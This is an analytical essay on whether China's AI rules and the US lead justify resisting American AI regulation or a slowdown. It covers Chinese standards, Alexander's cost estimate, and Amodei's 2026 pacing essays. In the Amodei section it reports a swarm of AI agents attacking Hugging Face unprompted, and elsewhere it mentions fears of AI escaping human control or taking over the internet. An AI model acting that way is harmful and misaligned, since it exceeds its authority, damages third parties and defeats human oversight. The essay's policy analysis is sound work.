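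No US statute requires an American company with the same chatbot to pass a government assessment before release. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that California, Illinois and New York have passed laws requiring top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and carries financial penalties, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.

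China is stricter about releasing chatbots to the public, but the three American states require more on catastrophic risk. The 31 risks in the Chinese standard include separatism, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. They don't explicitly include helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping human control.

### Copyright and "unfettered access"

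When Lehane made his prediction in March 2025, the Chinese measures, which forbid companies to infringe intellectual property rights in training, had been in force for 19 months. The standard that the Chinese authorities issued six weeks after his letter requires a company to put someone in charge of intellectual property and open a channel for complaints. The company may not collect data from websites that prohibit automated crawling. If it buys data, it needs a contract and evidence of where the seller got the material. An assessor samples at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and checks that it has a record of each. CSET reads the final text as barring copyrighted works from training data unless the developer has explicit permission, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI was asking Washington for.

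Censorship also restricts data. The 5 per cent rule applies to whole websites and datasets, and "illegal and unhealthy" covers anything that harms the national image. A developer who followed the rule strictly would probably have to give up some foreign news sites. The standard also requires companies to combine foreign data with domestic data in reasonable proportion, a constraint no American developer has.

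So "unfettered" is wrong as a description of Chinese law, though it could still be close to right as a forecast of what Chinese developers do in practice. The 2023 measures forbid infringement without defining when training on a copyrighted book infringes. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts of the standard are enforceable, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese AI companies. An American novelist would also struggle to find out that a company in Hangzhou had used her book. Lehane's claim would have been more defensible if he had written that China has copyright duties but enforces them weakly. He would still have needed evidence about enforcement, which he didn't offer.

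### Carr's case

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called on governments to slow the development of powerful models. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies and ends with global agreements that include China. Madeline Carr, who studies global politics and cybersecurity at University College London, objected in The Conversation on 29 September 2026 that this treats China as the "difficult final participant" in a system that the US and its allies must build first. She pointed out that China already has assessments, filing, technical standards and government oversight.

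Carr is responding to Amodei, who wants more regulation, so she isn't directly attacking the use of China to argue against it. But her point that China already regulates AI contradicts anyone who opposes American rules on the ground that China has none. It is less of a problem for Amodei, whose plan could still work and might even be easier to carry out.

Carr concedes that Chinese assessments are not identical to Amodei's evaluators, but argues that they perform some of the same functions. This is the weakest part of her case, because a Chinese assessor mostly checks whether a finished chatbot will produce forbidden or harmful content, whereas Amodei's evaluators would work inside the company while it was still building the model.

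Carr's better evidence on extreme risks is the AI safety governance framework 3.0, which the CAC published in September 2026. It covers the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear technologies and the possibility that humans lose control of advanced AI. It proposes continual safety evaluations and ways to intervene in an emergency, but these proposals don't bind developers. Carr quotes the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which in October 2025 described an earlier version as advancing frontier safety "without the need for heavy handed regulatory interventions." An American company could quote the same analysis to argue against regulation.

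### What the companies could reply

A lawyer for OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz could grant that China has all these rules and still defend the third premise.

Much of the system does control speech. CSET judged that a draft of the standard focused primarily on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The final version keeps that emphasis. Companies need at least 50 test questions for each risk in the categories of socialist values and discrimination, but only 20 for each other risk.

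Even so, China doesn't regulate AI only for political control. Only eight of the 31 risks come under socialist values, and those eight include pornography and the promotion of terrorism. The rest concern matters such as discrimination, privacy and reliability. The July 2026 rules on AI companions are even less political, and resemble what an American state legislator worried about teenagers and chatbots might propose. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that they require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and intervention when a user is in extreme distress. They also ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

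The exemptions in China's rules give the companies a better reply. The 2023 measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so they leave out research, internal use and products that a Chinese company offers only abroad. The rules on AI companions leave out tools for work, education and science, and they would not reassure an American official worried about Chinese cyberweapons.

The companies can find serious scholarly support on the question of enforcement. Zhang argues that the 2023 measures and China's local AI laws offer the public little protection, and that their main effect is to signal to industry that the state wants growth. The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. She thinks American export controls on chips reduced its incentive to do so further.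 She concludes that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The measures partly support her argument, since they include promises of public platforms for training data and more sharing of computing resources as well as duties.

Zhang was writing in early 2024, and there is evidence against her view. She herself describes the 2020–2022 crackdown on Chinese technology companies, which was faster than anything American or European regulators attempted and frightened off investors. In 2023 Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Enforcement intensified in 2026, largely because of the labelling requirements, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned two products of the technology giant ByteDance, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations.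 Large companies are therefore not immune, but labelling costs them little and doesn't slow them down, so these sanctions don't show whether officials would hold back a leading developer when doing so would be damaging.

Zhang does not draw the companies' conclusion either. She warns that leniency could let regulation fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters, and she wants more dialogue with China about safety.

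DeepSeek's R1 complicates the companies' argument against regulation. DeepSeek released it about 17 months after the 2023 measures took effect, and the company's public chatbot was subject to them. The rules may have been a real burden that DeepSeek overcame, or officials may have applied them leniently. Either way, the standard example of Chinese competition comes from a country that requires a security assessment before launch, a requirement American companies don't face at home.

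### Chatbots and frontier development

China regulates AI, and not only to protect the Party. An argument that depends on comparing the US with China is misleading if it leaves out China's rules. But the existence of those rules doesn't mean that China would limit the development of frontier models.

A chatbot that criticises the Party in front of millions of people is an immediate threat to it, while Beijing mostly sees a more capable model in a laboratory as an asset for growth, surveillance and national strength. Zhang observes that harms such as job losses and discrimination had not yet become serious threats to political stability, which helps explain why the state had been lenient about them. A government with these priorities would regulate release strictly and training loosely, which is roughly what China's binding rules do.

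This could change. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. According to *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), officials were preparing standards by November that would also cover the development stage, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control, but they gave no timetable. A binding rule that made a company stop training a model after it failed a safety test would seriously weaken the third premise, while another labelling rule would barely affect it.

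## Whether regulation would cost the United States its lead, and the 2026 debate over slowing down

Even if China never restricts the training of frontier models, American rules would cost the United States its lead only if they caused a long enough delay. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, implied in November 2025 that they might. At a conference in London he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. He complained that new rules in American states could result in "50 new regulations," while Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that ran Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Later that day he said in a milder statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America." A week earlier he had said in Washington that the United States was well ahead.

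Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running AI in China, and repealing an American state law would not change that. The number of regulations is a poor measure of their burden. A single licensing law could delay the training of a model by months, while fifty laws on deepfakes might not delay it by a day.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). With a figure for the lead, one can ask how much of it a given rule would use up.

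### Alexander's estimate

In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out whether regulation would make the United States lose its lead, in a post on Astral Codex Ten titled *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from the estimate that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. He then looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

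His calculation goes like this:

1. Two nonprofits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A big company pays higher salaries, so Alexander allows $25 million.
2. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing therefore adds at most about a thousandth to the cost.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent.
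4. The next round of safety rules might require outside audits and chips that report their location. He adds another 1 per cent for those.

If each training run costs 2 per cent more, the same money buys less compute, and the American advantage falls from 10 to about 9.8 (10 ÷ 1.02).

The added cost can be converted into lost time. If ten times the compute is worth one to two years, and each further tenfold increase is worth the same, then a fractional cost increase of *c* loses log₁₀(1 + *c*) times that period. The last row below is a worst case that Alexander himself raises, in which his estimate is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such burdens.

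| Rise in training costs | Compute advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

Regulation could in principle erase most of a six-to-nine-month lead, but only if it roughly doubled the cost of training a model. None of the laws Alexander considered would raise it nearly that much.

The inputs are guesses, and Alexander favours safety regulation, but his conclusion would hold even if his estimate were wrong by a factor of five. A more serious problem is that he converts delay into money. If a law makes a company wait 90 days for a government test, the company can't recover that time by spending more. The laws he considered mostly require disclosure and don't make anyone wait, but the Senate draft of September 2026, which would let the government block a model, could cause such delays.

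Alexander also concedes that some AI laws could hurt the United States in ways his calculation leaves out. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which, as passed, required institutions that use AI for important decisions to assess the risk of discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Such a law has little effect on training models, but it could deter a school or a small business from using AI at all. Alexander thinks China's best chance lies in using AI in factories, drones and public services. If Huang's fifty regulations were mostly like Colorado's, his case was stronger than Alexander's 2 per cent figure suggests, but it applied to those laws and not to safety tests for frontier models.

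Alexander even doubts that safety rules would slow the country down on balance. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect their models' weights from theft, and better protection would keep Chinese spies out. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might prevent an accident that would lead Congress to pass much harsher ones.

### More chips, but only months ahead

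More recent evidence supports Alexander on chips but suggests that the advantage gives the United States less time than he assumed. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper on competition with China that democracies had a substantial lead in compute. It cited an analysis projecting that the aggregate computing capacity of Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. This comparison overstates the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips.

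The models are much closer. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A gap in test scores doesn't convert neatly into months, but Sacks's figure of six to nine months is consistent with the eight months that the government's testers at CAISI estimated in May. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese developers smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres and distilling American models.

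Even with a shorter lead, a 2 per cent rise in costs uses up less than a hundredth of it. But a three-month wait uses up a third to a half of the lead Sacks estimates, compared with an eighth to a quarter of the lead Alexander assumed.

### Selling chips to the rival

Alexander's sharpest complaint is that some of the people who warn that safety rules would help China also want to sell China the chips that give the United States its advantage. He names Sacks, who opposed AI safety regulation while working in the White House to loosen export controls, and Nvidia, which lobbied to sell advanced chips to China.

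He relies on projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If Washington also allowed the sale of a powerful Nvidia chip then under discussion, it would add about twice as much. These ratios cover only new compute, so the overall American advantage would shrink more slowly, but the effect is still far larger than a fall from 10 to 9.8.

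Huang replies that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology (Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'*). He has also said that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and he wants developers everywhere to build on American products. On this view, the country that supplies the technology leads, even when another country has the best model at the moment. Someone who believes that can consistently oppose both state AI laws and export controls, since both hinder sales.

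The argument is coherent, but it requires China to accept dependence. Alexander thinks it won't, because Beijing has long wanted to make its own chips and can keep developing them while it buys Nvidia's. Events in 2025 support him. After the White House allowed some sales that July, Beijing announced a security review of Nvidia's chips and shut the company out, and Huang said its market share in China had fallen to zero. China's refusal to buy the chips also somewhat weakens the opposite fear, that it would use them to catch up. Whether or not the argument is right, Huang has a clear financial interest in selling to China, a market he put at $50 billion.

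Others defend chip sales to China by arguing that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Alexander asks them whether the United States should then pass very strict safety laws to make its own engineers more efficient too, and says they lose interest in the theory.

The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to everyone who makes the China argument. OpenAI, for example, complained about state laws and asked for strict chip controls in the same letter.

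### Amodei's slowdown

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted a version of the China argument. He thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). By 12 September he had changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

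Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which sped up progress and could leave people unable to understand or control the results. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

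China is central to Amodei's plan. He agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that Chinese developers could use one to dominate democracies militarily. He infers that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, according to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). But while the China argument treats the lead as a reason not to regulate, he sees it as time that American companies can use to work on safety, and he wants more of it. He asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years."

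Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a US lead of six to nine months is too short for that unless export controls lengthen it or China slows down as well. His case is stronger if Chinese developers get part of their progress by copying American models. Slower American progress would then give them less to copy, so each month of delay would shorten the lead by less than a month.

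Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks "lead" is too vague to support the argument. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and an advantage matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. He also points out that a large American lead could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan while it thinks it still can. Amodei's plan carries this risk because it depends on widening the lead.

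### Washington replies with China

Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, and *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind did too. Huang had dismissed the fears two days before the essay, telling a Goldman Sachs conference that the industry was talking about cybersecurity because it had products to launch (Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026)).

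A reporter in Ireland asked President Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces," but said the government could set some guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some guardrails but feared losing the country's edge over China, as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports. Two days later, Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing that edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi.

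Amodei proposed slowing down only as much as the American lead allows, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." In these remarks, Trump and Johnson responded as if he had proposed a halt. To rebut his actual proposal, they would have had to argue that the lead was too short to allow any slowdown or that export controls wouldn't preserve it, and neither did.

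Sacks wrote that if the company leaders didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to create it, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. This is a fair test of their sincerity, since nobody forces them to train larger models, but as a policy it is hard to reconcile with his warning in June. If a government-required slowdown would give China the lead, so would a voluntary one of the same length. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, which is partly why Amodei asked for the government's help.

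Some investors did not mention China in their replies. In a post that Global Times quotes, citing the BBC, Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Andreessen made much the same complaint about large AI companies in 2023.

### Would China slow down?

Beijing neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the talk of one by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for AI that benefits everyone. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony." Stan seems to have the timing wrong, because Global Times, the Communist Party newspaper cited for the remarks, places the ministry's statement a few days before the essay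 and describes it as a reply to accusations of distillation.

Chinese experts in Global Times were more direct. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips. He has a point, at least about how the offer looks from Beijing. A government that believes the other side wants a pause to pull further ahead has little reason to join one. Amodei could answer that the Cold War powers negotiated limits on missiles while each tried to stay ahead, and that chip controls give China something to bargain for.

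Some Chinese developers reason much as American ones do. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he held back, other companies' models would advance anyway, and he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race." In the same post, which Irene Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI widely.

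Whether a deal is possible depends on what Beijing wants most. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, China would rather race ahead while the Americans held back, so it would sign an agreement only to cheat, and the agreement would need heavy penalties. In an assurance game, China would rather slow down together but fears being the only one to do so, and reliable inspections might be enough. People who say that China will never slow down usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, was assuming something closer to an assurance game when he hoped that Chinese developers would see the same dangers and agree to "mutual slowing."

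The two presidents met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but made no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The incident channel doesn't slow AI research, though it may keep an accident from becoming a crisis.

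When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not resolve their dispute over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

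This complicates the argument that the United States can't accept limits because China won't, since in Shenzhen the American president was the one who rejected international rules. But Xi risked little by calling for coordination. He knew that Trump would refuse, and he did not offer to restrict DeepSeek or Moonshot. The meetings are therefore evidence that Beijing is willing to talk about AI safety, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would accept a limit on training.

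Amodei is cautious about what China would accept. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei ranked four possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible, but that testing models before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He thought a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Cold War SALT treaties on nuclear arms, was just about possible, and that a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

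### How much delay the lead allows

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he now proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answered the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways of slowing China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also opposed broad federal preemption, which Andreessen Horowitz had sought for two years.

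Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by six weeks and try a 14-day version of the waiting period. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran these measures through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The six-week delay therefore adds little safety, and it can't plausibly be said to endanger the American lead.

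The longer waiting period would have a larger effect. The group estimates that, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule designed to slow companies down would use up a large part of a six-to-nine-month lead without necessarily ending it. The China argument is therefore strongest against a deliberate speed limit, and it has almost no force against a requirement to publish a safety policy.

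Lifland thinks even this would be far too little. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down by other means.

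Even an advocate of a pause accepts that the United States should not fall behind for good. Unlike Trump and Johnson, he wants to find out whether China would slow down before assuming that it won't. But a pause that starts before there is a deal can safely last only about as long as the American lead, which would give negotiators months, while the first SALT talks took two and a half years.
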